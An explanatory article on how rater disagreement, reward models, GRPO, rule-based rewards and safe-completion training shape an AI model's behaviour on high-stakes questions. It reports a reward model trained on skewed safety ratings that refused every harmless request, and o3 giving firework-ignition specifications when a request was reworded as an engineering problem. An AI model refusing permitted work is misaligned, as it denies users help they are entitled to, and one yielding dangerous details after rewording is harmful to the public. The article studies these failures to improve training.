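Raters A and B flagged 80 of the 1,000 questions between them, but both flagged only 20. The strict tier therefore contains 80 questions if one flag is enough and 20 if both raters must agree. With the same labels, the method of combining ratings can change the size of a tier fourfold.

Majority voting rests on Condorcet's argument that a group is more reliable than its members when each is more likely to be right than wrong. Raters looking for medical errors often don't meet that condition. The table shows results for five independent raters who each catch 20% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound answers. The 20% is roughly the rate in Cecil and Freedman's test, and the 5% is invented.

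| Rule | Errors flagged | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 6% | 0.1% |
| At least one of five | 67% | 23% |

A majority vote of three raters is worse than a single rater at finding errors, because three people rarely notice the same error. It is very good at removing false alarms, so it is better suited to faults that most people recognise.

When the majority of raters disagreed with a safety expert in the data that Aroyo and colleagues collected, the majority was far more often the more permissive of the two. Each of 104 raters judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The majority's label differed from the expert's in 34% of cases. In 30%, only the expert called the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the majority did. Some of the 30% were not dangerous misses, because the questions also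 covered breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. The experts also help write the guidelines, so a label that differs from theirs is not necessarily an error.

A small panel's verdict also depends on who is on it. Based on the percentages for the lynching-tree conversation, a majority of three randomly chosen White raters would call it unsafe 30% of the time, compared with 78% for three Black raters. Written guidelines can protect a minority's view better than a vote. Mishra and colleagues found that Black raters' severity scores matched the judgement of the rest of the crowd less well than other groups' scores did. But their scores matched the verdicts of guideline-trained raters no less well than other groups' did, possibly because the guidelines covered harms to marginalised groups.

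In adjudication, someone else decides the disputed cases, or the raters discuss them. Ariel and Laban, who scored the full set of answers themselves, discussed any gap of two points or more. When an adjudicator decides, the boundary depends on that person's judgement. This is an improvement if a pharmacist is deciding a question about a dose, but on the religious-symbols question it replaces a real division of opinion with one person's view.

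An adjudicator also sees only the cases that somebody disputes. In the example with five raters, all five would miss a third of the errors, so the pharmacist would never see them. Of 1,000 answers with 50 errors, the pharmacist would have to check about 249 and would see 34 of the errors. That is a lot of checking, but a majority vote would have caught only 3 errors.

A company can also preserve the disagreement by recording that three raters in ten flagged a question, instead of just labelling it "ordinary". It can then choose what share of flags triggers the strict standard, based on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing a dangerous question does nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, the strict standard is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 10%. If the share of flags were a fair estimate of that chance, two flags in ten would be enough, while a majority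 rule would require six.

The share is often a poor estimate, however. If two raters in ten flag the cheese question, they may be the only two who have heard of listeria, and the danger is then certain. Two flags in ten on a political question may reflect how many people hold an opinion. Raters' reasons help distinguish these cases. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters separately how harmful they found an image and how harmful others would find it, let them answer "unsure", and invited comments. If a comment mentions listeria, the company can see that it needs to call a doctor, which it couldn't learn from the number of flags.

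## What happens to a tier when ratings become a reward

Even if every rater recognises a dangerous question and applies the strict standard correctly, the training data may not show that a stricter standard was used. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and a comparison cancels anything that affects all the answers equally, as a higher quality bar does.

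### What a comparison leaves out

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for predicting which answer will win a comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual version. Each answer to a prompt x has a score r, and the chance that answer a beats answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

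The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns the gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose two answers have scores of 6 and 8. Both would pass on a film question, where the bar is 5, and both would fail on a drug question, where the bar is 9. Measured from the bar, the scores are 1 and 3 for the film question and −3 and −1 for the drug question. The gap is 2 either way, so raters prefer the better answer 88% of the time on both questions, and the data doesn't show that both drug answers were unacceptable.

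The same happens with any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until the formula predicts the raters' choices well. Since c(x) never changes a prediction, collecting more comparisons or hiring better raters can't reveal it.

A bar of 7 would fall between the two answers. The better one would still win, but raters might choose it more consistently because the other now fails. If failing takes 3 points off an answer, the gap grows from 2 to 5, and the better answer's chance of winning rises from 88% to 99%.

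A tier affects the reward model only if it changes which answer raters prefer or how strong a preference they record. InstructGPT's exception for high-stakes domains could reverse a preference, because raters would choose a slightly inaccurate but much fuller answer to a question about packing, but would choose the more accurate answer if the question were about ibuprofen.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes another rule that reverses preferences. The researchers compared answers to 100 legal questions, each with six variants of the retrieved source material. Attempting the question ranked above abstaining if the material contained the answer, and below it otherwise. The researchers discarded ties, which left 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons. Two attempts at an unanswerable question count as a tie, so the data excludes the cases where both answers break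 the rule.

Preference strength is a less reliable way to convey stakes, because the reward gap between two answers in the Bradley-Terry model measures how consistently raters prefer one of them, which may have little to do with harm. Suppose four in five raters prefer a tidy answer that doubles a toddler's dose of paracetamol, because they haven't noticed the strength of the syrup. The reward model learns a gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4, in favour of that answer. A spelling mistake that every rater notices could lower an answer's reward more than a dangerous error that few notice.

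### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the language model tries to earn high rewards without drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give the best solution to this trade-off:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is that probability at the start of training. The number β sets the penalty for drifting from π_ref, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

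Adding c(x) to every reward multiplies both the top of the fraction and Z(x) by exp(c(x) / β), so the policy, meaning the model's probabilities for each answer, stays the same. Even if a reward model somehow learned the stricter bar, the policy would not learn it from the rewards. If the better of two answers to a drug question earns −1 and the other earns −3, the model learns to give the better one, because it has to give some answer.

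Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It has the same limit because it starts from the same two formulas.

The cancellation fails if the model can abstain and the bar doesn't lower the score for abstaining. Suppose abstaining scores the same as the bar, which is 5 for the film question and 9 for the drug question, while the two real answers still score 6 and 8. If the model starts out equally likely to give any of the three answers and β is 1, it ends up abstaining on 4% of attempts at the film question and 71% at the drug question. Developers who want a bar to affect behaviour should therefore include abstaining answers in raters' comparisons.

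A stakes weight behaves differently from a bar. If a developer multiplies all rewards for high-stakes prompts by w, the formula contains exp(w × r / β), so the effect is the same as dividing β by w. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, a model trained with β = 1 and no weight gives the better answer 73% of the time. With w = 3, it does so 95% of the time.

The weight lets the model move further from its original behavior when a mistake would be serious, which is sensible if the rewards are right. But it also amplifies the reward model's errors. In the paracetamol example, the gap of 1.4 makes the trained model recommend the overdose 80% of the time. Tripling the rewards raises that to more than 98%.

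### How GRPO removes a stakes weight

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1-Zero model, can remove the weight as well. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the algorithm compares their rewards. The result for each answer, its advantage, determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the formula:

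advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three answers earn 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The table shows what happens when a developer triples the rewards because the prompt is high-stakes.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After subtracting the mean (0.5) | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation (0.294) | −1.02 | −0.34 | 1.36 |
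| Tripled reward | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| After subtracting the mean (1.5) | −0.9 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation (0.883) | −1.02 | −0.34 | 1.36 |

Subtracting the mean removes any bar that applies to the whole prompt. The tripled differences remain after that step, but the standard deviation has also tripled, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The algorithm therefore makes the same update as it would for a question about a film.

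A heavy penalty for one bad answer does affect the advantages, because it changes the gaps between the answers' rewards. If answer 1 contains a dangerous error and its reward falls from 0.2 to −2, its advantage falls from −1.02 to −1.40. But in a group of three, no advantage can fall below −1.41, however severe the error.

In a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The worse answer therefore gets the same advantage whether it misspells a drug's name or recommends a fatal dose. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) show in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that GRPO with groups of two amounts to learning from pairwise comparisons.

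If all the answers in a group fail and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A strict rating standard makes this more likely on difficult medical questions.

The division also changes how much each prompt counts. Liu and colleagues point out that prompts count for more when their rewards hardly vary, usually because the prompts are very easy or very hard. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the weight on a small improvement as 1 / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. A film question that the model gets right 99% of the time would therefore have about five times the weight of a drug question that it gets right half the time.

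Some variants leave out the division, including Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". An older method, RLOO, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor. With either method, tripling the rewards triples the advantages.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division by the standard deviation also improved quality and variety when the rewards came from a Bradley-Terry-style reward model. When rewards are noisy and close together, their standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the noise.

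The division can also make a model overconfident. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained models to forecast events. Those trained with the division picked the right outcome about as often as those trained without it, but stated probabilities that were too extreme. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also found that the division favours overconfident predictions. This matters for high-stakes questions because a model can't apply a 5% limit on errors if it underestimates how often it is wrong.

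But removing the division can cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format. Without the division, none did, and the model's accuracy fell slightly. Normalising each reward separately worked best, with 81% of outputs in the right format.

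A developer can also keep the division and apply the stakes weight afterwards, by multiplying the advantages by 3 for high-stakes prompts. Using each of those prompts three times as often would have a similar effect on average. Either way, someone has to label the high-stakes prompts, because the reward alone no longer contains the weight.

### Recording more than a winner

Developers can ask raters for more than a winner. One option is to record the strength of each preference and use it as a margin. *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin m inside the training loss:

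loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

In Lambert's example, the chosen answer has a quality score of 5 and the rejected one has a score of 2, so the margin m is 3. If the reward model already scores the chosen answer 2 points higher, the loss without the margin is only 0.13, and training would do little to separate the answers further. The margin raises the loss to 1.31, so training keeps pushing them apart.

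*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models because the improvements shrank as the data grew. That choice makes sense if the goal is average accuracy, but the average may not show a drop in accuracy in a small tier.

Strong preferences are also easier to learn. Llama 2's safety reward model agreed with raters on 94% of safety comparisons where they marked one answer as significantly better, but on only 55% where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. If raters barely notice a serious error, the comparison falls in the second group, where the reward model does little better than chance.

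*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of training reward models on the same prompts and answers. Raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and also compared the answers in pairs. The table shows how often the resulting models chose the right answer on the RewardBench test.

| Training method | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 91.5% | 90.5% |
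| Winner with a margin | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Winner, with strong preferences weighted more | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Absolute helpfulness scores | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Absolute scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7% | 94.3% |

The margin improved results on safety but worsened them on reasoning and difficult chat questions, so the overall score stayed the same. The safety part of RewardBench tests whether a reward model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it, not whether the model applies a stricter standard to answers about drug doses. RewardBench also compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't show whether a reward model has learned a minimum standard that answers must meet.

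Absolute scores can teach a reward model how strict the standard is for a topic. If the model has to predict that raters gave two film answers 3 and 4 but two drug answers 0 and 1, it can no longer shift all the scores for a prompt by an arbitrary amount. The guideline must still define the numbers for raters. The scores reflect the tier if 2 means "just good enough for this topic", but they may not if it means "average quality".

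In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested whether these levels matter in practice. They trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between answers, and another learned only the differences. Each model then selected the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts.

At the larger of two model sizes, the version trained on averages selected answers that raters had scored 0.118 points higher on the scale from 0 to 4. The other version ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). A developer who tested the models only by comparing answers to the same prompt would therefore have chosen the version that was worse at judging levels.

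Training on comparisons doesn't force a reward model to learn the right level, but the model can still learn some of it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models, three of them trained on comparisons, and subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. This left the ranking of answers to the same prompt unchanged, but with all six models, the answers selected from the pool became less helpful. Models trained on comparisons may learn something about the level because features that make one answer better than another also vary between prompts.

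Absolute scores have weaknesses too. When raters in the study by Wang, Bukharin and colleagues gave two answers the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *AffectOmni* (2026) notes that when a language model does the scoring, its standards can drift and its scores can bunch together.

Developers can collect both absolute scores and comparisons instead of choosing between them. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an AI judge that gives each of two answers an absolute score and then picks a winner. Its training rewarded accurate scores as well as correct choices, and penalised scores that contradicted the choice. In 78% of groups, all the judge's attempts picked the same winner, so rewarding only the choice would have taught it nothing from those groups. The developers also left out the division by the standard deviation,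 because it would have exaggerated small differences in the accuracy of the scores.

Raters can also reject every answer. NVIDIA discarded such rejections, but Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train on them. They treat "none of these" as another option in the comparison, with a score equal to the prompt's bar. The rejection rate then reveals the bar, and the extra option doesn't affect how the answers compare with each other. For the answers that score 6 and 8, the formula predicts that raters will reject both 4% of the time when the bar is 5 and 71% of the time when it is 9. In both cases, it predicts that 88% of the raters who pick an answer will choose the better one.

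Rho and Lee fix the score for rejection at zero, so the sign of the reward shows whether an answer is acceptable. A chatbot could then write several answers and pass the question to a person if none scores high enough.

One experiment used 1,000 film-review prompts and a small language model, and counted a continuation as acceptable if its sentiment was positive enough. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 continuations for each prompt produced 210 unacceptable ones that the reward model had approved, up from 104 with a single continuation, because generating more made it more likely that the reward model would overrate a bad one. Generating the continuations in two batches and accepting only those above a stricter threshold cut the number to 63, with a small drop in average quality.

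However, a program simulated the raters with the same formula that the reward model assumed, and every prompt had the same bar. Rho and Lee expect people to reject more answers to factual questions than to creative ones, but the experiment did not test this.

A reference answer can also set a fixed standard. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge to compare a model's answer with a high-quality reference. If a pharmacist has written a reference that just meets the medical standard, two bad answers about paracetamol will both lose to it, and the data will show that both failed. The drawback is that someone has to write a good reference for each prompt.

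Comparing answers to different prompts would also connect their scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends this because the answers usually differ more, which makes the ratings more reliable. But it is hard to say whether an answer about blood thinners is better than one about films, so a guideline would have to define "better".

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) found that people preferred models trained on how much better one answer was than another, rather than only on which was better. For future work, it suggests asking raters how much of a fixed budget they would pay for the better answer. This could capture stakes directly, since a sensible rater would spend more to avoid a wrong drug dose than a wrong film title.

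### Learning the stakes from the text

Unless the developer gives the reward model the rater's tier label, the model has to learn that "two-year-old" and "my eight-year-old's syrup" signal a stricter standard.

A reward model may get few high-stakes examples to learn from. OpenAI's contractors marked as sensitive 6.9% of the prompts they checked from the training set for InstructGPT's reward model. At that rate, the full set would contain about 2,300 sensitive prompts. That figure overstates the size of a high-stakes tier in some respects, because "sensitive" meant likely to provoke strong negative feelings, as a sexual or political text might, though the label might miss a routine question about a drug dose. Only about 125 test prompts, or 3.9%, asked for advice.

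The reward model learns about the tier only from high-stakes comparisons in which the strict standard changes the winner. Suppose 4% of comparisons are high-stakes and the standard reverses the winner in 5% of those. It then changes 0.2% of the training data, so a reward model could learn nothing about the strict standard and still predict 99.8% of the raters' choices.

Cleaning the data can further reduce the number of high-stakes examples. Wang and colleagues report that NVIDIA filtered out tasks with potentially unsafe prompts or answers before raters saw them. The filter covered profanity and harmful or illegal content, so ordinary medical questions may have stayed in. But a reward model trained on the dataset would have few of the most dangerous requests to learn from.

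A company can correct this by collecting more comparisons on medicine, law and other high-stakes subjects. If it lets raters reject every answer, though, it should not add extra copies of those rejections. Rho and Lee warn that changing how often rejections appear in the data shifts the threshold the reward model learns.

A reward model that sees few examples of the intended rule can rely on features that usually accompany good answers. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open reward model trained partly on Anthropic's public comparisons. It used GPT-4 to label the texts for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, and estimated how much each feature added to the reward.

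The reward model gave a harmless text 2.09 points more than a harmful one with otherwise similar features, and an eloquent text 0.81 points more than a less eloquent one. Training on Anthropic's data had improved the balance, since the earlier version gave 1.40 points for eloquence and took points away for harmlessness. But rewriting texts in a more positive tone still made the model's scores more likely to conflict with people's judgments.

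In 26% of pairs, the reward model preferred the answer that people had rejected. Some of these disagreements were probably human errors, because on pairs where the reward model always disagreed with the human choice, GPT-4's labels tended to disagree with it too. Still, an error rate anywhere near 26% could easily hide the effect of a rule that changes 0.2% of comparisons. A bonus for eloquence is also dangerous if the developer multiplies rewards on medical questions, because that multiplies the bonus too.

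Stating the context helps, but reward models don't always use it. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends on information missing from the prompt. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins should win if the writer is a student in a nutrition class, but one about sales should win if the student is entering a business competition.

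Without the context, models were right about half the time, as the design intended. One existing reward model reached 87% accuracy when a short criterion stated which features mattered, but only 75% when a description of the user's situation implied them. A chatbot usually has to infer the stakes from the user's situation, since a parent asking about a dose, for example, rarely says to apply the medical standard.

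The models sometimes failed to follow even explicit instructions. When the researchers told the same reward model to pick the worse answer, its choices still matched the original human preferences 65% of the time on one dataset. A model that followed the instruction would have matched them well below 50% of the time.

Pitis and colleagues show that the reward model's error is at most the sum of two parts, one from judging badly in the right context and the other from assuming the wrong context. A rater using tiers can likewise misjudge the answer or put the question in the wrong tier.

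Training on examples where the preference reverses raised accuracy from 75% to 96% for contexts that described a situation. GPT-4 had written both the training and the test examples, so real conversations would probably be harder. But the method suits high-stakes tiers because the stakes determine which answer is better. A company could take the question "Can I eat this soft cheese?", asked once by someone planning a picnic and once by someone who is pregnant, and show raters the same two answers each time. The better answer for the first user might suggest what to serve with the cheese, while the better answer for the second would explain how to check whether the cheese is safe.

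## Rewards that state the tier or the severity directly

During training, a developer can have a language model grade each answer against the written guideline, rather than have a reward model infer the guideline from comparisons. The grader then has the standard that applies to each request, and the reward can reflect how bad a fault is.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI developed an early version of this method for GPT-4 after having problems with human ratings. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which some raters preferred answers that referred users who mentioned self-harm to a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help people in other countries.

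In the other case, raters collected four answers to each safety-related prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. The model trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in OpenAI's test set. OpenAI had told the raters to collect varied answers, but not how often the answers to a harmless request should include a refusal. Only a third of these requests had a refusal as a bad answer, so the ratings included three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Although the safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, they led it to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. OpenAI fixed the data by including a refusal among the lower-ranked answers to every harmless request.

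Rule-based rewards replace the safety ratings with a written policy. The policy sorts requests into categories within four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm) and assigns each category one of three response types. A request for malware gets a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help. Someone who asks for a method of self-harm gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress but gives no method. The model should comply with a request to classify or summarise hateful text.

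OpenAI then breaks each response type down into small true-or-false statements, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. OpenAI adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. It sets the weights so that an ideal answer outranks a flawed one, and a flawed answer outranks one with disallowed content. Small statements help because language models are better at spotting an apology than at rating an answer against a long policy. People labelled only 518 answers, which OpenAI used to tune the grader's instructions.

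OpenAI researchers compared three models without knowing which model had written each answer. The human-ratings model used the repaired data.

| Training | No disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is an average of the first two columns that falls sharply if either is low. It weights safety and helpfulness equally, so the model with no safety data scored higher than the one trained on human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the rule-based model produced disallowed content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the human-ratings model. A developer who considers an unsafe answer many times worse than a needless refusal could reasonably prefer the human ratings.

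The method specifies the correct type of response for each category, but it barely grades severity. All disallowed content falls into the same bottom class, whether it is a crude insult or advice on killing someone.

### From refusing to answering safely

OpenAI's next method, deliberative alignment, teaches the chatbot the policy text itself. People don't have to label answers, because the reward model, which is given the policy, also filters out poor training examples. OpenAI found that o1, its first model trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that look dangerous. But o1 also reasons at length before answering, which may explain part of the improvement.

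The model still had to choose between complying and refusing, so its answers depended heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3, a later model trained the same way, for the current, battery and wire length needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres. It gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

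Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model first learns to choose one of three response modes:

- **Direct answer:** answer fully when the request is harmless.
- **Safe-completion:** give general guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but doesn't ban it.
- **Refusal with redirection:** decline when even a partial answer would be unsafe, explain briefly why, and offer an alternative.

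OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity, which had banned anything close to advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model can, for example, describe in general terms how car thieves work.

Reinforcement learning then refines the model's choices, using the product of the helpfulness and safety scores as the reward. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by refusing with a good explanation and offering safe alternatives. The table shows invented scores for three answers to the firework question.

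| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed specifications | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| General guidance and where to find the rest | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

The general guidance gets the higher reward. If the detailed answer had a milder fault and a safety score of 0.8, its reward would be 0.72, which would be higher than the general guidance's. The two answers tie when the detailed answer's safety score is two-thirds (0.6 / 0.9), so a small change in how the grader judges severity can change which answer the model learns to give.

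Multiplication also discourages bare refusals, because a safe but useless answer earns almost nothing. If a developer adds the scores instead, a model can collect the safety points by refusing everything. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this "criterion bleeding". *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trained a model that handles images and text with a summed reward and a separate penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the penalty was about as large as the reward for safety, the model swung between refusing too much and answering unsafely, so the researchers had to make the safety reward much larger.

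The product has its own weakness, because its lowest value is 0. The model therefore loses only the reward it could have earned with a safe answer when it commits a severe violation. If the detailed answer has probability q of being a severe violation and is otherwise safe, its expected reward is 0.9 × (1 − q), which is higher than the 0.6 for general guidance whenever q is below one in three. If a severe violation earned −19 instead of 0, q would have to be below about 1.5% for the detailed answer to have the higher expected reward.

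### How safe-completion performed

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illegal activity. It compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair were similar to o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in design, training data and general ability. Each model wrote four answers to each prompt.

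In the controlled pair, safe-completion made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same when the request was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Among safe answers to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a 1-to-4 scale. Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because a bare refusal scores 1, a useful alternative scores 3, and safe-completion trains models to offer alternatives. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking's safety was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

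The unsafe answers that remained were also less harmful. OpenAI tested 620 prompts related to biological risks and had a model grade the harm in each unsafe answer. The grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder harm, although the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor.

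Human raters gave a more independent check. Three to five people compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| | Refusal-trained | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Rated more helpful than its pair | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the share of answers that raters called clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. Since the controlled pair differed only in safety training, these results are good evidence that a reward based on severity can make a model's mistakes less serious without making it refuse more.

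According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster GPT-5 model was better than GPT-4o at avoiding help with illegal activity but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI staff reviewed the sexual exploitation failures and judged them to be of low severity. That judgment fits the pattern of milder mistakes, but OpenAI was assessing its own model.

### A reward model that reads the guideline

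A developer who changes the standard for a topic normally has to collect new ratings and train a new reward model. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a reward model that reads the guideline each time it scores an answer. To teach the model to recognize how strict a guideline is, they needed pairs of texts that differed only in strictness.

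Researchers had a language model divide each topic into types of violation and rank these by severity. The model then wrote a series of guidelines, each banning more types than the last. For violence, the loosest guideline might ban only severed body parts, while a stricter one might also ban blood and threats.

A stricter text should flag every answer that a looser text flags. To measure how often this held, the researchers ran a classifier on a set of unsafe answers under both texts. They kept a pair of texts only if they could be 95% confident that the stricter one would flag more than 95% of the answers flagged by the looser one. If the looser text flags 200 answers, the stricter text has to flag at least 196 of them. If the looser text flags fewer than 59, there is too little evidence to keep the pair, even if the stricter text flags all of them.

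The test was necessary because loosening a guideline's wording did not always reduce the number of answers flagged. When language models rewrote a guideline, they sometimes failed to follow the instruction to allow certain content, possibly because their training had made them cautious. Even after the test, two of the researchers read 100 of the remaining pairs and found that only 85% matched the intended order. A company that relaxes a sentence in its rating manual should therefore check whether its raters or AI graders become more lenient.

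During training, the reward model scores the same answer under both texts and learns to give it a lower safety score under the stricter one. Unlike in an ordinary comparison, only the standard changes, so the reward model learns the difference in strictness. Even so, a chatbot trained on the scores will behave differently only if the stricter text changes which answer scores best.

Jiang and colleagues used the reward model to train a small language model for five settings, including film production and a publisher in the Arab world. They multiplied the safety score by the helpfulness score, as OpenAI does, and compared the result with models trained on scores from two other graders, a general-purpose Llama model and the safety classifier Llama Guard. Their reward model gave the best combined score in every setting, with both training methods they tried.

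With reinforcement learning, however, most of the improvement came from helpfulness. The models trained with the new reward scored lower on safety than those trained with the general-purpose grader (0.77 to 0.85, against 0.87 to 0.94) but higher on helpfulness (4.7 to 4.9, against 3.0 to 4.1). That may be a good trade for a film company's rules on violence, but it would be a poor one for drug doses, where the combined score would hide the extra errors.

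The reward model also can't get clarification when a guideline contradicts itself. When a guideline banned violent content in one place and allowed it in another, the model flagged 32% of violent answers. It flagged 95% when the guideline only banned the content and under 1% when it only allowed it. Long manuals often contain contradictions, and a grader that responds by flagging some answers and passing others gives no sign that anything is wrong.

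### A safe answer can still be wrong

All these rewards mainly measure how well an answer follows a policy on harmful content. None of them sets a higher standard of accuracy for questions about medicine, law or money.

A parent might ask how much of an eight-year-old's paracetamol syrup to give a feverish toddler, and a model might recommend 7.5 ml, twice the correct dose. The answer contains no hate speech, sexual content or help with a crime, so a grader that checks only for those would give it a safety score of 1. A helpfulness grader that rewards the tidy layout and misses the strength of the syrup could give it 0.9. Even a grader that notices the error might deduct no more than it would for a wrong date in an answer about a film, unless its instructions mention stakes.

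Other developers set explicit penalties for medical mistakes. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 3 points for a suggestion that is unsafe for the particular patient, 2 for invented information and 1.5 for failing to ask a critical question. The penalties fall into two groups, and only the largest in each group counts, because faults of the same kind often occur together. These penalties can take the reward well below zero, which isn't possible when the reward is the product of helpfulness and safety.

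*Beyond Information Seeking* (2026) tested whether such distinctions help by training two versions of a model to choose questions for patients before a diagnosis. One version's reward treated every wrong diagnosis as equally bad, while the other's gave more weight to missing a serious illness. Their training was otherwise the same. The weighting cut the rate of high-severity misses from 6.9% to 4.35%, and overall accuracy rose from 91.3% to 93.1%. Each version was trained only once, but the result is direct evidence that stating severity in the reward can change which mistakes a model makes.

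### Weighted rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with a weight for each, and it can include accuracy. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, based on reference answers. A smaller model then marked which criteria each answer met, and the reward was

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

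Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about avoiding common mistakes, called pitfalls, had a weight of 0.9.

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give over the first four hours to a man with severely acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria, the formula and the safe dose, along with three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. Their weights add up to 5.3. An answer that gets the dose wrong but meets every other criterion earns 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81, while one that only states the right dose earns 1 / 5.3, or 0.19.

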